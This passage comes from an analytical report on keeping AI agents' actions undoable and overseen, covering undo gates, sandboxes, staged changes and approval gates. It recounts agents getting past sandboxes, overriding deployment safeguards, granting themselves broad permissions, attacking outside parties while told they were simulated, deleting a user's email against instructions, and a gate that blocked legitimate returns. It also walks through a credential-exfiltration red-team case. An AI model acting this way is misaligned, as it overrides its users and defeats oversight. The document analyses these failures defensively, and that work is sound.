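- **Restoring the saved copy** worked when nobody had touched the file since. When a colleague had, it erased the colleague's work every time.
- **Restoring only if the file was unchanged** never lost anyone's work, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever there had been a later edit.
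- **A three-way merge**, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, it stopped and left the file alone.

The registry labeled the tool for making a Git commit (a saved set of changes) R1 because a command called a soft reset can take the branch back by one commit. This worked for an ordinary commit. But if a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work wasn't lost. When the agent's commit had completed a merge, the reset brought back the files but not the markers that record a merge in progress.

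In SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs, the agent created a table and the researchers undid this by deleting it. Deleting a plain table returned the database to its earlier state. Deleting a table that numbers its rows automatically left an empty internal table behind. This residue is harmless, but it makes the action compensable rather than exactly restorable. If someone had added a row before the undo, deleting the table deleted that row too. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the start and the end would have shown a perfect recovery despite the lost row.

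Undoing an update to an existing row went better, as long as the researchers had saved the old value. The tool commits each update before it returns, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. Instead, a reverse update restored the old value without affecting changes to other rows. It applied only if the row still held the agent's value, so it did nothing if someone had changed the same row again.

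The browser tests show that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. An agent closed a tab that contained unsaved writing, and the researchers tried to reopen it. Text from a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text from an editor with formatting came back in none of the three. If the page had been saving every change locally, the plain text came back in all of them. The browsers were set up differently, so the results don't establish that Safari itself caused the loss. The cause hardly matters for oversight, because the same request to close a tab can be harmless or can destroy unsaved writing, depending on how the page was built.

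A test of recovery has to check that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there. The second condition gets harder to meet the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, because restoring an old backup can erase the work people have done since. A mistake may therefore pass the point of no return even though the backup still exists.

### Looking for an undo before acting

A fixed label can't take account of the current state, such as whether a reservation still allows changes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that tries to construct the undo before it lets the action through. The gate assembles the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls, then goes through the proposed tool calls from last to first and looks up an inverse for each in a human-written list. If this yields a complete undo sequence, the gate scores it.

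Each undo step u gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. The person who writes the list gives each entry a weight w for their confidence in it, and the score depends on the kind of undo:

- An exact inverse scores w.
- An undo that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for what it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee.
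- Using up something irreplaceable, or causing an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

POLAR's default policy blocks an action if no complete sequence of steps would undo it, or if the sequence scores below 0.80. Suppose undoing a change takes two steps. One is an exact inverse with a weight of 0.95. The other is a compensation with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The whole sequence also scores 0.72, so the policy blocks the action. If the agent's plan also includes sending an email, the score falls to 0, however easy the rest is to undo.

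Taking the minimum makes sense for irreversible steps, since a single one rules out recovery. It makes less sense for long sequences. If each of ten steps had an independent 90% chance of working, all ten would work only about 35% of the time, but the minimum would still be 0.9. However, the scores are one person's judgement of each kind of undo, not probabilities, and POLAR never runs the sequence to see whether it works.

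The threshold also gives less fine control than it appears to, and whoever sets it is in effect deciding which compensations are acceptable. Among 979 plans that POLAR approved, only four scores occurred: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. A threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.80 would have rejected the 105 plans at 0.81, all of which relied on the costlier kind of compensation.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six agent models in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Average task reward, which measures whether the agent did what the task required, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The largest gain was for a small Llama model on airline tasks, from 0.29 to 0.47. The largest loss was for gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks, from 0.46 to 0.21. Both of the models that did best on airline tasks without a gate did worse with one.

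In retail, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returning and exchanging delivered items, which are often what the customer has asked for. This may explain the losses there. Actions that are hard to undo should be checked, but they shouldn't be refused just because they are hard to undo.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline list contains none, so the gate refused nearly every change the agent proposed. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. Apparently, a weak agent that makes many wrong bookings can score better when nearly all its bookings are blocked.

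Reward doesn't measure prevented harm either. Nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so we can't tell from the experiments how many mistakes POLAR stopped. But POLAR does give a reason for each refusal that a person can inspect, such as a missing inverse or an effect outside the system.

### Undoing after the agent has acted

Other systems let the agent act and rely on undoing its mistakes. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an early example, GoEx. It let a person see the result of an action and then undo the action, on the theory that people find it easier to judge a result than a proposed command. For actions that couldn't be undone, its designers aimed to limit the possible damage.

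Later systems automated more of the process. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM (2025) applies the saga to agents by generating a compensating action for each step when it sets up the workflow, then running those actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026), which repairs faults in cloud systems, groups its changes into limited transactions and has a dedicated undo agent that keeps a stack of what the system has done. It keeps or reverses each transaction based on a measure of severity.

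That works for a cloud service because signals such as failing requests show when things get worse. Many of an agent's mistakes produce no such signal. For example, a payment to the wrong supplier looks like any other successful payment until somebody complains, and by then the money may be gone.

Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM's approach. It raised task reward over an unguarded agent in seven of the 18 combinations, about as often as POLAR did. The result is little evidence of how well SagaLLM itself works, and reward has the same weakness here as a measure of safety.

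Results are better for a related problem, where the agent has made no mistake but the user changes their mind halfway through a task. Zhai and colleagues' system finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new request and that the agent can't exactly reverse. It undoes the work from that step onward, compensating where it has to, and replans the rest. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, its results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from those of starting over, and it threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools were simulated and came with correct reversibility labels, which real tools generally lack. Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can fully satisfy the new request if the conflicting step is irreversible.

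Rolling back an agent's memory without undoing its actions can lead it to repeat them. If an agent pays an invoice, crashes and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the payment, it has no record of having paid and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a 2026 system that records irreversible effects and restricts what the agent may retry after a restore.

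## Sandboxes and staged changes

An action is easiest to undo while the operator still controls its effects. A sandbox can keep many effects under the operator's control by restricting what the agent can access.

Suppose a company wants an agent to delete inactive customers from a database. It could use a sandbox in three ways:

- **Containment.** The agent works in a limited area, so a bad command can't also damage the accounting system.
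- **Rehearsal.** The agent runs the deletion on a copy, and someone looks at what disappeared before anyone touches the real database.
- **Staging.** The agent prepares the deletion as a draft, which takes effect only when someone releases it.

Containment limits the damage from a bad action. Rehearsal and staging also give someone a chance to stop it.

### What enforces the limits

Several kinds of software can enforce a sandbox's limits, and many products combine them:

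| Layer | What it restricts | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system rules | Which files a command may read or change, and whether it may use the network | Change or delete anything in the writable folders, and often read files elsewhere |
| Container | Programs get their own view of files and processes, but usually share the host computer's kernel (the core of its operating system) | Anything inside the container, including damage to folders the host shares with it |
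| Virtual machine | Programs run on a separate operating system with its own kernel | Anything inside the machine, including damage to shared folders |
| Network proxy | Which outside addresses traffic may reach | Use any function that an approved address offers, unless the proxy also checks the requests |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that combines operating system rules with a proxy. A command can change files only in the project folder. The same limits apply to every program the command starts, so hiding a deletion in a script doesn't get around them. A filter that reads the text of commands is weaker. Zhong, Liao and colleagues point out that an agent barred from using the usual deletion command can delete the file from a Python program instead (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

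The sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet. Its traffic must pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the destination against a list of approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. The file and network limits depend on each other, because a hijacked agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and get onto the network.

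This sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in file tools and its MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer unless the user puts the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork's users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so the limits shouldn't depend on users approving exceptions. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user shares, and one sharing mode allows edits but not deletions. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside and left code execution inside.

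A sandbox can also keep credentials away from the agent. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the real GitHub token. But Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools typically run the terminal with access to the user's own credentials.

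In an Anthropic security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. The request came from the agent's own user, so little about it looked suspicious. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped this.

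### Fewer prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before running commands that stayed within the sandbox's limits. The figure does not measure harm. A sandbox alone can reduce oversight of mistakes inside the project. For example, a command that deletes half the project folder may once have needed approval but now runs without it.

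Such mistakes are common among the cases people report. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of those 207, the harm reached beyond the project. Most of the rest presumably happened inside it, where a typical sandbox lets the agent write. The reports show that a sandbox can work as designed and still allow a serious loss, though public complaints can't show how often agents cause harm.

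### Rehearsing on a copy

Ordinary approval prompts show a command but not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs the command first and asks afterwards. It works as follows:

1. The system saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the proposed command there, with the network switched off.
3. An approver decides whether to allow the command, knowing what it did.
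4. If the approver allows it, the agent continues from the new state. If not, the system deletes the changed container and starts a new one from the snapshot.

With a staged change, the command runs only once, so the approver judges the actual result that will be kept. A test on a separate copy is less reliable, because somebody must then repeat the action on the original, which may differ from the copy. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes customers who have never placed an order, and tests it on Sunday's copy of the database. The script removes 40 abandoned accounts, as intended. On Monday morning 15 people sign up, and when the company runs the script on the real database that afternoon, it deletes them too, because they haven't ordered anything yet.

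One remedy is to release the specific changes produced in the rehearsal instead of the command. If the approved change is limited to a list of 40 particular accounts, it won't affect the new customers. Even then, the release step should check that those 40 accounts still have no orders.

Rehearsal also shows little about effects outside the copy. With the network off, *Shall We Approve?* can report that a command tried to contact an outside address and which files it had read beforehand. That is useful warning of a leak. But the outside service never replies, so the approver doesn't learn what the service would have done or what the command would have done next.

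### Staging and release

Programmers already stage most of their work. Suppose an agent has to fix an error in a company's invoicing software. It works on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main code. It may edit dozens of files, undo some edits and run the tests many times without changing any customer's invoice. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, which shows every line it proposes to add or remove. A reviewer reads the changes and the test results, then merges the branch or sends it back.

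The same method works for data. An agent that corrects 200 customer addresses can edit a copy, and the system can list the old and new value for each. After approval, one transaction writes the corrections to the live database, skipping any address that has changed in the meantime.

In both cases, the agent can make hundreds of tool calls without anyone approving each one. The release needs review instead, because it puts the results of all those calls into effect. Staging only delays the effect if the reviewer merges a long pull request after reading the first page, or if the agent can merge it without a reviewer.

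YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, holds all of an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user commits them. The agent can't commit its own changes. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before letting the agent read sensitive files.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but took this for normal behavior. The real files were still safe because nobody had committed the changes,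 but a user would have had to spot the problem at the final review. That would have been far easier than in most real projects, because the test projects had at most 41 lines of code.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about equally often with and without YoloFS, but needed 0.4 user interactions per task with it and 0.9 without it. Zhong and colleagues counted only interactions that the agent needed to continue, which excludes the final review, so the experiment doesn't show that users would spend less time on oversight overall.

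#### Staging messages and other external effects

A message can also be staged before it is sent. *Cordon* puts file changes in a shadow copy and outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It also records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. If an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarizes the log and drafts a message to colleagues, the system can trace the message back to the password even if the password no longer appears in the text. A check of the message alone could miss this connection.

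Cordon's designers tested it on 45 tasks in which an unprotected agent caused a harmful effect. Cordon stopped all 45 effects before release. Simplified versions of nine kinds of existing defense stopped 14 and detected another five too late. The comparison favors Cordon because each existing defense was used alone on its five tasks, while a company would normally combine several. The designers also built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for.

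If Cordon crashes partway through a release, it resends a message only when there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves a record for someone to examine, so that it doesn't send the message twice.

*Atomix* (2026) uses staging for agents that pursue several plans at once. If an agent prepares bookings at three hotels before choosing one, the system can submit the chosen booking and discard the other two. Without staging, the company might have to cancel the two unwanted bookings, if the hotels allow it.

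### What saved states cost

Rehearsal and staging both need an earlier state to return to, and saving it takes time. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a prototype that copied a whole 250 MB project before the agent changed anything. Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. The paper gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times imply about 39%. The prototype blocked all 20 attempts at forbidden commands and reversed all 20 induced failures. These tests came from a suite of only ten scenarios, so they show that the mechanism can work but don't establish how reliable it would be in practice.

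Saving only what has changed is much faster than taking full snapshots. *Planarian* (2026) reports that doing so after every tool call added 1% to the running time of nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On a set of software deployment and operations tasks, the figures were under 3% and 59%. YoloFS took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. The computer's time is therefore a poor reason not to stage changes. These measurements leave out the reviewer's time, which probably matters more.

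A snapshot can also be incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that many agent systems restore files but not the memory of running programs. After such a rollback, a program may keep using information from a version of a file that no longer exists. The agent then works in a state that never occurred before, and a test that checks only the files won't reveal the mismatch.

### Exceptions to the boundary

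An agent with no network access and no accounts can do little harm outside its sandbox, but it also can't download a software library, look up an order or send an invoice. Each exception that makes the agent more useful also gives it a way to affect things outside the sandbox.

Users often face this choice one command at a time. OpenAI's Codex ran commands in a sandbox by default, and when one failed there, it asked the user for permission to run it outside. In the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Zhong and colleagues found that these requests showed the command but not the damage it would do. They also found reports that sandboxes blocked test suites and software builds, and that the repeated requests for exceptions that followed led users to turn the sandbox off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be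 configured, and offers automated review as an alternative.

A permanent exception can allow more than its author intended. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed that address. An outside security researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was approved. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token. It now regards an approved domain as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available there.

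Isolation can also interfere with other oversight. Companies often run security software that watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but it couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### When the boundary isn't there

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no access to the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company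 that supplied the test environments, knew about the misconfiguration.

Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. By the end of that month it had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

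The false assurance opened the boundary, and it may also have made the models less careful, because a model has less reason for caution if it believes that everything within reach is fictional. In July, Anthropic thought the models had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as part of the exercise. By September, after a fuller assessment, it had concluded that they had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs of this, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

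These conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and Anthropic had deliberately left out the cybersecurity safeguards that its released models have. But an ordinary company can also misjudge a boundary, as PocketOS misjudged the limits of its token.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation, monitor the tests live, and have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording remains a valid instruction even if a configuration error makes the second false.

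Verification can't rule out flaws that nobody knows about. In the breach that OpenAI disclosed, its models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Agents may also try to get around a boundary that blocks their task. In Anthropic's simulations of coding work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get past its sandbox in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because they depend on how it built the simulations.

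In the 2026 incidents, the boundary was open and nobody was watching, so the only remaining protection was the models' own judgement. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed the exercise included it and continued. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized the system was real, but when Anthropic reran that test from earlier points, the model usually kept going.

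## The agent's own decision to stop and ask

In ordinary use, the model's judgement is the first protection, because the model chooses what to propose before a harness or sandbox has anything to check. If an agent can't tell which of two suppliers to pay, it can ask the user instead of making a tool call. Asking normally ends the agent's turn, so it does nothing else until the user replies. Claude Code does this when it pauses to ask for clarification.

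A pause prevents harm only if the agent still has the relevant instruction in its context, sees that it applies, asks before acting and then waits for a real answer. Each of these steps has failed in tests or in use.

### Training and written policies

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes how the company trains models to be careful. OpenAI trains the model on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Some of the training covers how to use common sense when acting as an agent. OpenAI also penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks.

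OpenAI also trains the model to follow a confirmation policy. This policy is part of the deployed agent's instructions and lists when the agent must get the user's approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain communications. Users can add their own rules, such as "don't delete anything without asking me".

OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the confirmation policy. The models worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project management applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. These are the shares of bad outcomes:

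| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy more than halved Sol's overall rate. It made much less difference to Astra, which was already careful. For both models, the policy helped most with transactions, perhaps because a purchase is easy to recognize as something that needs confirmation. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, possibly because an agent can paste a confidential figure into the wrong document without recognizing that it has a decision to make.

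The table counts only outcomes, so it doesn't show how often Astra avoided harm by asking and how often by choosing the safe route, or how many needless questions it asked. A model that asked permission for everything would do very well on this test. OpenAI has also updated the model since these results; the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November.

### Restraint in ordinary work

OpenAI built those tasks to be hard, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. To measure behavior in ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each write a new one, with another model simulating the tools' replies. A monitor then looked for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's,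 which for Astra is about one task in 1,600.

In several of Astra's flagged cases, asking the user a question would have been enough. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When asked to deploy an urgent change from an unreviewed branch, it edited the deployment script to make an exception to a safeguard that allowed deployments only from the main branch. When asked to set up an hourly helper for failing code checks, it gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions, which also removed a check on another agent.

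OpenAI's diagnosis is that models are too eager to finish and read their instructions too permissively, assuming they may do anything not clearly prohibited. This also fits the company's tests of how models respond to obstacles such as an "access denied" error, in which Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

Models may behave better when they suspect a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed suspicion. So expressed suspicion doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though the models may not have written down every suspicion.

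### Asking without waiting

Two tests of Astra on difficult cybersecurity tasks gave very different impressions of its restraint. In OpenAI's test, the model could cheat by attacking a server other than its assigned target. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on such a server, while Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated a cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In that exercise, Astra attacked outside parties in various ways, including contributing malicious code to an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers.

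Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the exercise's rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The clearer instruction helped a great deal, but someone had to foresee the problem to write it.

The institute also found that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it noted in its reasoning that the messages were automated. Asking did not stop the agent in these cases, because it also decided what counted as an answer. A person reading the log might still be reassured to see that it had noticed the problem and asked about it. The institute cautions that Astra frequently considered whether the environment was simulated, which may have made it bolder than it would be with real targets.

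An agent may also recognize that an action is wrong and still not stop to ask. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which it has since updated twice, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analyses of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them.

### How often agents exceed their authority

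The most detailed study of the problem, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorized, and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. In one task, the user wants an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but isn't authorized to post from the user's account.

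Nothing the agent reads states which action is forbidden, so it has to infer the limit from the request. The test environment is designed so that the agent can take the forbidden action but can also finish the task safely. A simulated user replies to the agent's questions and refuses any proposal that would cross the limit.

The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

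The paper's one-in-five figure is best read as the rate at which agents overstep in awkward situations. Its conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them is too strong, because the tasks were based on known failures and each put some pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure was malicious content planted by a third party. The researchers also counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed in advance, so agents may have overstepped in other ways too.

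Several of the study's comparisons bear on whether developers can rely on restraint:

- **Harm made little difference.** In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be chance. If the agents were weighing the consequences, one would expect a bigger difference.
- **More reasoning didn't help overall.** The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Sol did somewhat better with more reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5 somewhat worse.
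- **Ordinary pressures were worse than attacks.** Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions.
- **One good run didn't guarantee the next.** The researchers ran 30 tasks three times in each configuration. In 24.3% of these sets of three, the agent overstepped at least once.

#### Did asking help?

In 31.8% of runs, agents asked the user something before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

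This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that asking caused the better behavior. An agent that is cautious on a given task may be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. The simulated user was also better than most real ones, since it always replied and never approved something by mistake.

In 313 of the runs in which an agent overstepped, it asked the user at least one question. In 214 of these (68%), it asked only after its first unauthorized action. In the other 99, it had asked at least once beforehand and overstepped anyway, and may have asked about something else or disregarded the answer. Finding many questions in a log is therefore poor evidence that the agent asked the right one in time.

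An agent can also stay within its limits by getting very little done. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study of 13 models, gave agents a choice between a laborious permitted method and an easy unauthorized shortcut, with no attacker involved. In one setup, the study found that agents overstepped less, but the share of tasks they completed without overstepping also collapsed. A low rate of overstepping therefore means little without the rate of completed work.

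### Summer Yue's inbox

Both studies tested what an agent did with the instructions it was given, but in a long task the agent may no longer have them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. On her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

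Yue says that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026). A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing earlier material with a shorter version so that work can continue. If the shorter version leaves out "wait for my approval", the agent continues the task of deleting email with no instruction to wait. Yue's agent kept deleting despite several messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer and ended its processes.

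Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes its reply: "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this reply is weak evidence, although it seems to contradict Yue's explanation. Her question contained the rule, so the agent could agree that it had broken the rule even if the rule was no longer in its context when it was deleting. Compaction is the likely cause, but this isn't established because nobody has published a record of what the compacted text contained.

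If the failure depended on the amount of mail, Yue could learn little about how the agent would handle the real inbox from its weeks of good behavior on the test inbox. Short benchmarks have the same weakness. One of the pressures in the benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues is enough material to make an agent lose track of an early detail. But they limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, and they acknowledge that failures that emerge over days may not appear.

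Developers can make this failure less likely by keeping such rules in the standing instructions, which the harness can supply again after each compaction. The agent could still fail to follow the rules.

### Restraint alongside a gate

The best argument for relying partly on the agent is that it has information a fixed rule lacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old drafts, and the folder also holds a colleague's unfinished contract. A rule about deletions would either hold them all for approval or allow them all, unless someone had written an exception for colleagues' contracts. The agent has read both the request and the files, so it can delete the rest and ask about the contract. It can also ask before accepting a supplier's offer, whereas an approval check on payments would apply only after the company was committed. The agent needs only a way to reach the user.

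But asking, like following a written instruction, tends to fail when the agent misjudges the situation. An agent that mistakes the contract for one of the user's abandoned drafts won't ask about it. Stopping to ask is therefore more useful when the agent knows it is unsure than when it is confidently wrong.

A model's own restraint seems to matter even when there is an outside check. According to the developer site Tenten, OpenAI measured unintended behavior in computer use with and without Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain actions. Auto-review lowered the rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. Even with Auto-review, the more careful model, Astra, had less than half Sol's rate. The reviewer removed about four-fifths of Sol's unintended behavior but only a quarter of Astra's. One possible reason is that the mistakes a careful model still makes also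 look reasonable to another model, although with rates this low the difference may rest on few cases.

OpenAI calls alignment its main lever against misaligned behavior, but its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment alongside sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Treating it as one safeguard among several is sensible. A well-trained agent sends fewer bad actions to the gate and raises doubts that nobody wrote a rule for, but it shouldn't decide whether the gate applies, because the agent that most needs stopping may see no reason to stop. If Yue's mail service had required her confirmation before deleting anything, the emails would not have been deleted even if the agent had still forgotten her instruction.

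## Approval gates that execution cannot bypass

A confirmation rule of that kind is an approval gate, a point where execution halts until an authorized decision permits the action. Weaker arrangements can look much the same to a user:

- **Notification.** The mail service alerts Yue that the agent is deleting her email, but the deletion goes ahead whether or not she sees the alert.
- **Log entry.** The service records each deletion, and perhaps who approved it, but nothing checks the record before the next one.
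- **Request in the prompt.** Yue's instruction to wait was of this kind, with nothing to enforce it.

Most agent products have something like an approval gate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 products could ask for approval while the agent was running. Fourteen let users write rules, but often in ordinary language that the agent itself must interpret and obey. Wang and colleagues consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

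### How a gate pauses an action

A gate shouldn't send every action to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies deny rules, which block dangerous actions, and then allow rules, which let low-risk actions through. Everything else, including any action that nobody foresaw, goes to a person.

Software has to do this sorting. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends using fixed rules rather than a language model. A model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be misled by the same planted instructions and mark a dangerous request as low-risk.

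*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes what can happen during the pause. Suppose a finance agent asks to pay a $4,800 invoice. The system saves the complete call, including the payee and the amount, and sends a request to the approver. It also tells the agent that the payment is pending, so the agent can work on something else. If the approver agrees, the system runs the saved call rather than a new one from the agent, so the amount can't change during the wait. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal and the reason.

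An agent that is refused may look for another way to do the same thing, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it met an "access denied" error. So the gate has to cover every way to produce the effect. Bhattarai and Vu propose a strict version, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of action types. A checker that contains no language model allows or denies the choice, and if it is allowed, a separate adapter rather than the model makes the actual tool call.

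### Why a recorded "yes" is not enough

A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out. She may have read Tuesday's version of the code, while the agent is about to merge Wednesday's. The tests may have passed when she looked and failed since. The company may require a security specialist to approve this kind of change, and Alice isn't one. The agent may also be able to merge the code without any check of the log.

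An approval must cover a specific action, based on specific evidence and under a specific policy, and the agent must be unable to act without it. Current coding agents don't always meet this standard. *Approval Laundering* (2026) examines cases where the agent ran something the user's approval didn't cover.

### Guarded commits

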